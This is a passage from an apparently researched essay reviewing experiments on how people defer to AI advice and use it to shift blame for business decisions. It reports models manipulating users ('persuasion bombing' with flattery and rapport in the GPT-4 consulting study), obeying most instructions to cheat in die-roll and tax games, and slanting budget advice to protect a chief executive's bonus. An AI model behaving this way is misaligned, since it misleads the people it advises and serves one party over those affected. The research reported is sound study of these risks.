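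Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let participants decide whether to ask a model. They adapted puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. Many people think of ten cents, but the answer is five. In the first study, 359 people attempted seven puzzles, and about two-thirds of them had access to a chatbot running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On a random selection of puzzles, hidden instructions made the chatbot give the tempting wrong answer with a short rationale.

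People with access to the chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Across all the puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, including those where people didn't open it, they asked for its answer and adopted it roughly 42% of the time. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

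Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender": a person stops constructing an answer and adopts the machine's as their own. A team that takes a chatbot's reply for an independent judgement does something similar, but then has to present the answer to someone else.

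Shaw and Nave also tried to change the behaviour. In a study of 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy but did not reliably change how well people distinguished good advice from bad. In a third study, with 450 people, they paid for correct answers and gave feedback after every puzzle, which weakened the pattern but did not remove it.

### Executives and managers

Students solving puzzles may behave differently from people who make business decisions for a living. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making*, which predates ChatGPT, describes a study of 140 senior executives in the United States. All were asked whether they would invest in the same technology, which could open up new business, and read that an AI system for evaluating opportunities recommended investing. They then said how likely they were to invest and how much they would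 commit.

Given identical AI advice, some executives invested up to 18% more than others, depending on how they usually made decisions. Analytical executives were reluctant to give up control, while those who tended to postpone decisions were happy to hand this one over. The article calls people at that end of the range "delegators" and suggests that they may use AI as a "personal insurance policy" in case things go wrong. That would be a motive for decision laundering, but whether AI protects them in this way depends on how other people assign blame, which a different set of experiments tests.

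The 18% figure measures differences between executives. It does not measure the effect of AI, because the article describes no comparison group that received either the same recommendation from a person or no recommendation. A bold executive might have invested more regardless of who gave the advice.

In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed nearly 300 managers and executives a chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's recent share price and asked them to predict the price a month later. Half could then put questions to ChatGPT, and the other half discussed the share with their peers. According to Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, the researchers chose Nvidia because demand for AI had raised its share price so much.

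The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to their peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. However, the accuracy result depends on Nvidia's share price in a single month, and the optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate if the price had soared. The rise in optimism and confidence is better evidence because it does not depend on the market.

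Even that result has several possible causes. ChatGPT may have been more bullish than the peers, or its fluent analysis may have made people surer of a view they already held. Talking to a colleague also exposes a person to disagreement and the risk of looking foolish. The finding is still useful to an organisation choosing between consulting a chatbot and holding a meeting.

A model may also steer managers towards a particular kind of solution. *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that managers who used ChatGPT on a problem about employee behaviour and working conditions were more likely to propose controlling staff than to propose people-centred solutions. A manager unaware of this leaning could easily present the result as neutral advice.

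### Recommendations with written reasons

Making a model give reasons that people can check is a limited safeguard, because a language model can write a plausible case for almost any option, and its stated reasons may not be what produced the answer. Experiments in this area test whether reading such reasons makes people better at spotting mistakes.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, recruited 320 people online. Participants used a short table of facts to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also read an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each whether they had been right.

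The explanations did not improve accuracy. People relied more on predictions that came with a neutral explanation than on predictions that came with none, and an exploratory analysis indicated that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive explanations, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, raised reliance less, possibly because participants found them unconvincing. An ordinary business memo is more like the neutral explanations.

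A field experiment on innovation screening found a stronger effect on a more realistic task. MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, funds start-ups that address social problems, and its staff usually filter out about half of the applications before outside judges see them. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 real submissions to a 2024 competition on health equity. The screeners were 72 Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates and 156 students or recent graduates, and each screened between 10 and 30 submissions.

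The researchers used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to recommend passing or rejecting each submission on five criteria. Solve's screeners regarded three criteria as factual, such as whether the product had reached the prototype stage, and two as matters of judgement, including whether the submission was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. Each participant worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with bare recommendations, or with recommendations and written reasons. The figures below show how often the screeners' decisions matched the AI's recommendation. People working without AI never saw the recommendation, so their column shows how often they would have agreed anyway.

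| What the AI recommended | People without AI | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Most of the change came from the recommendation alone, without written reasons. Written reasons made a clear difference only when the AI recommended rejection on a matter of judgement, where people had no fact to look up and had disagreed with the AI most often when working alone. Solve's own people and the students deferred to the AI on these judgement calls to a similar degree.

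The AI's strictness was partly a human choice. GPT-4 scored how likely each submission was to pass each criterion, and the researchers set the bar at 75% so that the results would fit Solve's aim of rejecting more than half. Lane and colleagues call this threshold somewhat arbitrary. With it, the AI passed 20 of the 48 submissions. People working alone passed 68% of the submissions they screened, compared with 62% for those who saw only the AI's recommendations and 57% for those who also read its reasons. The screeners who used the AI had moved towards a target that the researchers had built into it. If a rejected applicant had complained, a screener could sincerely have pointed to the AI's assessment without knowing that anyone had set a target.

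Lane and colleagues also compared the decisions with outside judges' ratings of the submissions, but the results differ between versions of the research. In the early version, people given recommendations without reasons chose better submissions than people working alone or people who also read reasons. In the conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, both AI groups did better than people alone, and the reasons added no further gain. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version in which only recommendations without reasons improved quality, and reasons made people reject more of the submissions that an expert panel would have let through. In all three versions, written reasons increased compliance without improving decisions.

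The researchers suggest that people read the reasons instead of checking the submission. Mouse-click data give this some support. When the AI recommended rejection on a factual criterion and gave reasons, people who clicked around the submission more were more likely to overrule it. This doesn't prove that extra checking caused the disagreement, since people who already doubted the AI may have gone looking for evidence.

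Wording alone can also change choices, as *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) shows in two experiments with 529 people choosing products. A language model wrote explanations that mentioned a verified fact about a product's sustainability. Stating the fact plainly left choices at chance. Describing its good consequences, or mentioning that other people made the same choice, roughly doubled the odds that someone chose the sustainable product. People also found the choice easier and were no less satisfied with it. The experiments used accurate information to promote a worthy goal, but someone who wanted plant A closed could reword a memo in the same way without changing any figures.

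Explanations can still help when they make checking easy. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people worked with an AI on reading comprehension. Checking the AI's summary and explanation was as hard as reading the passage themselves, so they tended to accept its answer. The researcher Helena Vasconcelos argues that people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task. At the packaging company, one sentence saying that the unit costs included head-office overhead would have been easier to check than several fluent paragraphs about efficiency.

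In *Preference for Explanations*, Alex Chan of Harvard Business School studied how people allocate loans with the help of an AI's predictions. The HBS AI Institute reports that people readily used the predictions but were much less keen to see explanations when fairness conflicted with their financial interest, since an explanation might reveal bias. By avoiding the explanation, a person can follow a profitable recommendation without learning anything that would make it harder to defend.

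### Challenging the model in conversation

Users can object to a chatbot's answer, but objecting inside the chat may not work well as a check. Randazzo's phrase "persuasion bombing" comes from *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study of Boston Consulting Group staff who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, reports that the researchers analysed 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's answer. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants at 244. The 72 may be only those who tried to check the answer.

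The researchers coded the model's replies and found that they escalated in stages. When a consultant first asked for justification, GPT-4 gave more statistics and detail to support its original recommendation. When questioned further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and gave assurances of transparency, but kept the same recommendation. If the consultant persisted, its replies combined claims to credibility with logical argument and attempts at rapport. For example, it would admit an error but call it minor, or use "we" as though the two were partners.

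This behaviour could make a weak recommendation look well tested. An analyst could truthfully tell the board that they had challenged the model several times and that its answer had not changed. But every challenge would have gone to the same model in the same conversation, and each reply would have given the analyst more text to paste into the memo. Walsh reports that the researchers advise checking facts outside the chat and having a separate AI system look for counterarguments.

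The education writer Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 is an old model and that the task may have had no correct answer. He also points out that a business student might defend a recommendation against a professor's challenge without being manipulative. His point about the task limits what the researchers can conclude, because a model that keeps its position on a question with no right answer may just be consistent. A model that changed its mind at every objection would be no more useful. The transcripts are good evidence of how the model replied but weaker evidence of how the replies affected people, because the published summaries describe no comparison with consultants who challenged a less insistent model.

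### Experts, stakes and older models

The choice of participants and tasks in these experiments may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by working quickly. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks suited to their work. A few of the nine did too, and they found much weaker effects.

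In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, the software improved overall performance, but automation bias in its purest form occurred at a rate of about 7%. The pathologists tended to keep their first assessment when the software contradicted it, whether or not the software was right. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though it may have made the resulting errors more severe. Unlike the packaging company's directors, the pathologists had formed their own view before they saw the AI's.

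Training may help too. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, a target-identification task. The cadets made a first judgement, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Compared with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who did the same task, the cadets were less prone to automation bias and had better calibrated trust in the algorithm. Kahn and colleagues attribute the difference to military education and exposure to AI but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets volunteered for a little course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

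Whether people defer to AI depends on effort as well as expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and when they already had a favourable opinion of AI. The report adds that automation bias seems to vary with how accountable people are. Most of these experiments leave out accountability, since participants did not have to defend their answers to colleagues later.

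The tasks were also short. Lane's screeners had a two-and-a-half-minute countdown for each submission, and Marusich's participants earned $5 for a session that most finished within 20 minutes. A board that meets over several months can ask for more evidence, although the packaging company's board spent its twenty minutes discussing severance terms and the press.

Many of these experiments used old models. Lane's screeners and the Boston consultants used GPT-4, and the participants in Marusich's and Shaw and Nave's experiments used GPT-4o. Marusich and colleagues ran the same prompts through newer models and found the explanations similar enough that they did not expect different results, but they did not test the new explanations on people. The model's age matters less where researchers instructed it to be wrong, as Jones and colleagues and Shaw and Nave did, because a newer model could presumably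 follow the same instructions and argue at least as well. However, those experiments made models wrong far more often than a good current model would be on similar questions, so they show how people respond to bad advice but not how often they would receive it.

Better models may also receive less scrutiny. In a review, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's field experiment *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters who received higher-quality AI assessed applicants less accurately than those who received lower-quality AI, because they put in less effort. The HBS AI Institute quotes Dell'Acqua's warning that people may start "mindlessly following" a system that appears too good.

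None of the experiments described here tested boards. The participants consulted the AI or read its advice directly, whereas a director typically receives a recommendation that a colleague has requested, edited and put on a slide. A more direct test would give boards the same proposal, labelled either "The AI recommends A" or "Finance proposes A", and count the questions directors asked about each version.

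### Weighing deference against benefit

People who defer to a model may still make better decisions than they would alone. In the 2024 review that Hill cites, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while there were gains in tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

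When people were better than the AI at a task, working with it tended to improve their results, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to make its results worse. One likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the machine's advice is bad. The pooled experiments ended in mid-2023, so few of them involved the kind of chatbots managers now use.

Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Help from a language model raised their accuracy by 10%. But when the researchers made the model equally likely to be right or wrong, people working with it did 4% worse than the model alone. Participants were poor at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

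Deference alone is therefore weak evidence of harm. If a model is right 90% of the time and a manager 60% of the time, the manager should usually follow the model, but an experiment that measured only agreement would count this as bias. In Lane's experiment, for example, recommendations without explanations raised both agreement and quality. A better measure is whether people follow good advice more often than bad. By that measure, the explanations in Marusich's experiment did harm, because much of the additional trust they produced was in wrong predictions.

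The comparison also depends on having a standard for a good decision. Puzzles and exam questions have correct answers, and Lane and colleagues could use outside judges' ratings. Parts of the plant decision have similar standards, including whether head-office costs belong in the comparison. They don't, and a strong current model that could read the accounts might well notice this. The finance department would then do better to follow the model than to defend its own spreadsheet.

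## Experiments on whether a model's involvement shifts blame

A manager who uses a model as cover hopes to find the decision easier and to be blamed less for it. Experimenters have tested for both effects, mostly with games played for small sums of money, in which they can see who cheated and who lost money as a result.

### Cheating through a machine

The most detailed evidence on cheating comes from 13 experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). Most of them used a game in which participants saw a die roll on a screen and reported the number, earning one US cent for a one, two cents for a two and so on. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35. Honest reports therefore earned 35 cents, but nothing stopped participants from reporting a six every time and earning 60.

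In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program report for them. Those with a program instructed it in one of three ways.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No program | Reported each roll | about 95% |
| Explicit rules | Stated what the program should report for each of the six possible rolls | about 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the program: honest, sometimes inflated or all sixes | about 50% |
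| A goal | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The second study had 801 participants, and those offered a program could decline it. About half accepted, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

Two features of the design may exaggerate the contrast. People who reported their own rolls knew that the numbers had appeared on the researchers' screen, which tends to make people more honest. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so someone who set it carelessly would land there about one time in seven, which is close to the 15% observed. The main findings held when the researchers measured the size of the reported numbers instead, but careless dial-setting would inflate those numbers too.

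### Why a vague goal gives cover

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that people want the extra money but also want to think of themselves as honest and be seen that way by others. Explicit rules don't let them have both, because someone who wants the full 60 cents has to write a rule that reports a one as a six. With the dial, they only have to favour profit. The program works out which rolls to inflate, so they never have to spell out a lie, and if anyone asks, they can say that they left the details to the software.

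Business software can also let people get a dishonest result without asking for it. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental pricing algorithm, marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", that unlawfully fixed prices. A landlord could ask such a product for higher rents without asking anyone to collude. At the packaging company, a finance director who wanted plant A shut could tell the analyst to leave redundancy pay out of the prompt, but the analyst might repeat that instruction to the board. Asking for "the most efficient option" might produce the same memo, and that request would not look improper if the analyst repeated it.

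The explanation fits the choices people made, but the experiments did not directly measure moral discomfort. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions but could not clearly interpret the answers. They also did not expect honesty to fall from 95% to 75% under explicit rules, which gave participants no vagueness to use as an excuse. Some of the effect may therefore come simply from handing the task over.

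### Instructions in plain language

The results look different when people give instructions in sentences, as managers usually do with a chatbot. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for a language model to report the rolls on their behalf. By the participants' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, much the same as with explicit rules. People did not ask the model to cheat significantly more often than they asked the human. Perhaps they felt more uncomfortable putting the request into words than setting the dial.

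The human and AI agents' behaviour differed far more than the instructions they received. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act as agents and paid them for following their instructions. They repeated the experiment with a tax game, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that 35% of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. Across the two games, the human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while language models obeyed about 95% of them in the die-roll game and 60% in the tax game.

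The four models, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates can't be used to predict those of current models. Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. In the die-roll game, the only warning that usually worked on the three newer models was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity mostly failed.

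For decision laundering, the human refusals matter as much as the models' compliance. A finance director who wants a slanted analysis from a colleague has to find one willing to write it. In a further experiment, people chose human and machine agents based on their past records. They preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, but were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A manager who tries several models and keeps the one that gives the answer they wanted makes a similar choice.

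Using machines does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that people behaved more prosocially when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group risks a shared loss if its members contribute too little. Selfishness in that game also endangers the selfish player, whereas in the die-roll game it only takes money from the research budget. Closing a plant is not much like either game, because the people who make the decision keep their jobs and those who lose theirs have no say in it.

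### Taking advice and sharing a choice

The packaging company's board took advice from a model but still had to vote itself. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), participants rolled a die in private and reported the result after reading advice written by a person or by a model. According to *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), people lied more after reading advice that encouraged lying, and AI and human advice had similar effects. Participants also felt that they shared responsibility with the adviser to the same degree in both cases.

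*Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018), an older study, examined joint decisions in the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another who has no say. Earlier research had found that 26% of people chose the selfish split when deciding alone, compared with 65% when it took effect only if a second person also chose it. Kirchkamp and Strobel replaced the second person with a computer. If both chose the selfish option, each dictator's side received 6 units and the recipient 1. Otherwise everyone received 5. The computer chose selfishly as often as people had in earlier sessions, so the only difference was that the partner was a computer instead of a person.

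Kirchkamp and Strobel found no effect on how responsible or guilty the dictators felt, and only a small, statistically insignificant effect on their choices. An earlier conference version, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), had reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility. Because the result changed between versions, the work is poor evidence for either conclusion.

### What observers punish

After the airline Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa's German domestic fares jumped, and Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. Andreas Mundt, president of Germany's Federal Cartel Office, replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether he was right.

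In one experiment, 149 people at a German university attempted ten logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's payment. For some the agent was a fellow participant, and for others it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the participants did. The person whose payment was at stake could raise or cut the chooser's earnings by up to €4, and said in advance what they would do for each possible outcome.

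After a success, delegating made no significant difference to the reward. After a failure, people who had relied on their own answers received €0.85 on average, and those who had delegated to the algorithm received €1.30. Delegating to a human brought no such benefit, at €0.83 against €0.73. People who delegated to the algorithm therefore kept the credit for success and escaped part of the blame for failure. Participants don't seem to have anticipated this, since 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a human, a difference that could easily be chance.

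The evidence is thin. The gain from using the algorithm was barely statistically significant, and finding a significant gain in one group but not the other is weaker evidence than showing that the two gains differ. In an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, which Kirchkamp and Strobel describe, however, observers rewarded people who delegated to a human more than people who delegated to a computer, whatever the outcome. That experiment used a game about trust. People may forgive someone for giving a logic puzzle to a computer but still object when the decision is about how to treat another person.

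Leib and colleagues tested advice with a larger sample and real money. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4 recommending one of the options. A representative sample of 633 Americans could then spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three points from the decision-maker.

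Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing selfish people who had received no advice, and about a fifth less (4.34 points) punishing those who had been advised to be selfish. They punished people about equally whether the advice came from an AI (4.33 points) or a human (4.35). This suggests that a model protects a manager from blame as much as a human adviser does. But evaluators spent the most, 6.12 points, punishing selfish people who had ignored advice to be generous, so a manager who overrules a model's objections may be blamed more than one who never consulted it.

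Evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser, assigning most of it to the decision-maker and slightly more when the adviser was an AI. This difference did not appear in how much money they spent on punishment, which is a reason to be cautious about experiments that only ask for opinions.

### Blame follows control

Several recent experiments suggest that a machine's involvement increases the blame on the person. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), about 1,800 people across four studies read about a person who processed bank loans in a team with either an AI or a human colleague. An audit had found the team at fault, for instance because it discriminated against applicants, but nothing showed which of the two had made the mistake. Participants divided the responsibility between them on a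 100-point scale.

The human employee received 7 to 14 points more blame when working with an AI than with a colleague. This happened both when participants imagined being that employee and when they judged someone else, so people's usual readiness to excuse themselves did not reverse the effect. One reason seems to be that participants thought the AI had less freedom to act, a belief that statistically accounted for a little under half of the shift in the study that measured it. The scenarios were imaginary, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their predictions in advance.

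People also blame someone who does harm by following an AI's instructions. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about such a case and rated the person's blame at 86.5 out of 100 and the AI's at 57.2. When the AI asked only for money and the person decided to hack banks, the AI's rating fell to about 25.

These results are easier to reconcile with Feier's if we consider how much control the person had over the outcome. In Feier's experiment the algorithm did the whole task, and nobody could correct its answers. Nyilasy's loan officer worked alongside the AI and could presumably have checked it. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026) varied the person's control within a single experiment. Liu and Li told 300 adults about a legal decision that had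 given too little weight to mitigating facts. The participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 on a seven-point scale when the AI had only searched documents, 4.44 when it had made a recommendation that the reviewer could reject, and 3.87 when the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors. The AI's rating rose from 1.99 to 4.76 across the same scenarios.

Liu and Li changed the AI's role and the reviewer's powers together, so their results don't show which change moved the scores. Either way, an organisation that leaves its reviewers less to do may also shield them from blame, but only partly. The reviewer who could do little still scored near the middle of the scale, as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would predict.

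The choice of benchmark also matters. Feier's was a person who did the task alone, while Nyilasy's was a person who shared it with a colleague. A colleague can take half the blame, so someone who worked with an AI could be blamed more than someone who worked with a colleague, but still less than someone who acted alone. Leib's experiment included both benchmarks, and the results for AI and human advisers were similar.

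People do not always see automation as an excuse. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) ran two preregistered experiments about judges who use algorithms, using three representative US samples. They found no support for the shifts in blame they had expected.

### Managers who check a model's work

Most of these participants were members of the public judging strangers. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, studied 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. The managers reviewed budgets or job descriptions with deliberate errors. The researchers attributed the same documents to an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee.

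The labels made no significant difference overall, but they had an effect among the 23% of managers whose organisations listed AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts. In that group, managers who thought an "AI employee" had produced the drafts assigned about 9 percentage points less accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI than those who thought a tool had. They also caught 16% fewer errors and were 44% more likely to ask for someone else's review. One of the researchers, Matthew Kropp of Boston Consulting Group's research institute, told Fortune (2026) that people felt able to pass their accountability to the technology.

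Effects that appear only in a subgroup are less reliable than average ones, and companies that put software on their organisation charts may differ in other ways. Still, the finding does not contradict Nyilasy's. The bank employees knew that harm had occurred and compared an AI with a colleague, while these managers were approving drafts before anyone had complained. A manager may feel little responsibility when approving a document but a great deal after an audit.

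### An auditor with a conflict of interest

The closest test of whether an audience sees a machine as neutral comes from accounting. Auditors are supposed to be independent of the companies they check, and jurors may hold an apparent conflict of interest against them when an audit fails. Libby and Witz's *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts* (2024) reports two experiments that varied whether a person or an AI did the audit procedures and how careful the firm had been about its independence. When the firm had used AI, the appearance of a conflict had less effect on jurors' judgements of negligence. *Artificial Intelligence in Auditing*, their summary for practitioners, suggests that firms can use the technology to "reinforce perceived objectivity and trust in the audit".

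The jurors may have been partly right, since software that checks every invoice gives a compromised auditor fewer chances to ignore problems. But people at the firm still decide what the software examines and what to do about its warnings. If jurors overlook those choices, the firm gains the kind of protection that Rubel and colleagues describe in agency laundering.

None of these experiments tests the full claim that citing a model reduces the questions people ask. Libby and Witz measured negligence, and the others measured blame, responsibility or money. None staged a layoff, and Nyilasy's experiment on bank loans comes closest to a manager explaining a refusal. The people who assigned blame also usually received an accurate account of who had done what, which the packaging company's directors did not have. Leib's evaluators knew whether the advice was selfish, and Feier's participants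 knew that the algorithm was no better than they were.

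## Tests of whether the models are impartial

Jurors in Libby and Witz's study cared less about an auditor's apparent conflict of interest when the firm had used AI, perhaps because they assumed software does not take sides. Researchers can test that assumption on the models. An impartial adviser would give different advice to companies in different situations, but would not change its advice because the chief executive was asking or because the options came in a different order. Language models have had trouble with both requirements.

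### Fashionable advice

*Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, Harvard Business Review, 2026) tests whether a model's advice depends on the company that asks for it. The researchers ran 15,000 simulations on seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026).

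Each question presented two opposing strategies. For example, a company could compete through distinctive products or sell standard ones cheaply, or it could use technology to support its workers or to replace them. Other choices included long-term or short-term goals and central or local control. The researchers varied the type of company, from a start-up to a conglomerate, and the wording, from an open question to a request for the pros and cons.

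The models usually clustered around the same option, which suggests that they gave little weight to the circumstances. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary of the study, reports that almost all of them favoured distinctive products over low costs, and that they nearly always recommended supporting workers rather than replacing them. They recommended long-term strategies even where short-term measures might decide whether the company survived. Detailed descriptions of the company reduced these leanings only modestly. The models clearly differed on only one choice, between exploring new opportunities, which ChatGPT tended to favour, and exploiting existing strengths.

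Romasanta and colleagues call this habit "trendslop". They suggest that models learn it from their training text, in which words such as "differentiation" and "augmentation" have pleasant associations and "commoditisation" sounds like failure. *Mean Articulation Machines*, an article in Strategy Science, traces both the strengths and the weaknesses of language models to their sensitivity to how often things appear in that text. The explanation is plausible, but counting the models' choices cannot confirm it. The practical problem is that models would probably give a discount supermarket, which depends on low costs, the same advice to differentiate itself that they would give a luxury watchmaker.

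Models allowed to choose both options often did, and ChatGPT sometimes recommended both even when the researchers asked it to pick one. Strategy scholars consider such hybrids risky, because a company that tries to be both the cheapest and the most distinctive may end up without clear priorities. A "do both" recommendation also makes decision laundering easier, because somebody still has to divide the budget between the two strategies and can describe the result as the model's plan.

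In the simulation in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), a model playing the chief executive had to allocate resources after hearing conflicting advice from its finance, technology, operations and marketing chiefs. The strongest models explained why one concern should outweigh another. Some weaker models followed the finance chief or the marketing chief, while others acknowledged everyone's advice without weighing the views against each other. The weaker models' plans often looked plausible but performed poorly in the later evaluation.

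Uniform advice can still be good advice. Long-term thinking may be a sensible default when a model has little information about the company, and human consultants follow fashions too. The published summaries of the trendslop study don't mention any human strategists answering the same questions, so they don't show that a consultant would have done better. The result does undermine the belief, which Levina attributes to some business leaders, that a model offers an "unbiased, outside perspective". The model is outside the company, but an answer it gives to nearly everyone depends little on the company's situation.

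### Advice that favours the boss

So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, tested for sycophancy when nobody states a preference, which is harder to spot than a model agreeing with a user's stated opinion. They asked eight models how much a fictional company should spend on a particular investment. They told the models that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was $40,000 above the target in half of the trials and $30,000 below it in the other half.

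One of the investments was a research programme. Ending it would add $75,000 to operating income, enough to secure the bonus, but sacrifice later revenue. Every model had instructions to be objective and to consider long-term value. The background instructions differed in only two sentences, which made the model accountable to the chief executive, the board or an outside audit firm.

So and Imas scored each recommendation from zero for full funding to 100% for a complete cut. Some extra caution is reasonable when income is about to fall short, so they measured how much the effect of a shortfall depended on whom the model reported to. Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cuts 8.1 percentage points deeper when the bonus was at risk than when it was safe. For models that reported to the auditor, the increase was 4.3 points.

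The 3.8-point difference between those two figures falls just short of statistical significance by the usual standard, but the difference from the board and auditor groups combined is significant. Two other results strengthen the case. When the investment was a piece of equipment, whose cost would not reduce operating income, the bonus made no detectable difference. In a follow-up in which every model reported to the chief executive, the shortfall deepened the cuts by 12.2 points if the bonus was the chief executive's own and by 4.2 points if it belonged to another executive.

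Some recommendations also seemed chosen to protect the chief executive's bonus. Spending $45,000 of the research programme's $75,000 budget would have saved exactly the missing $30,000. When the bonus was at risk, 9.7% of the recommendations on research fell between $40,000 and $50,000, compared with 2.2% when it was safe.

The effect varied widely between models. Five of the eight cut significantly more when the chief executive's bonus was at stake, by 9.5 to 18.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini did not. So and Imas chose the eight partly because they expected them to differ, and several were small or already old by the time of the main tests in April 2026, so the average is weak evidence of how the newest models behave. The study also had no human comparison group. A human analyst might change a recommendation even more to please a chief executive, but a board reading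 a memo from the chief executive's own analyst would know who the analyst worked for.

Telling the models that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the recommendation reduced its effect from 9.7 points to 1.9. A general instruction to consider all stakeholders barely changed the effect. If the packaging company's finance director earns a bonus for cutting unit costs, an honest analyst could mention the bonus in the prompt and tell the model to disregard it, but someone using the model as cover would have reason to leave the bonus out.

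### Flawed premises and accidental cues

Models sometimes contradict a manager. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, a 2025 study of whether models keep putting money into failing investments, a model advised a vice-president who wanted to invest more in a division the company had already backed. It supported the plan in 5.6% of 500 runs when the earlier investment had gone well, and in none of 500 when it had gone badly. Business schools have warned against this mistake for decades, so the model may have recognised the lesson.

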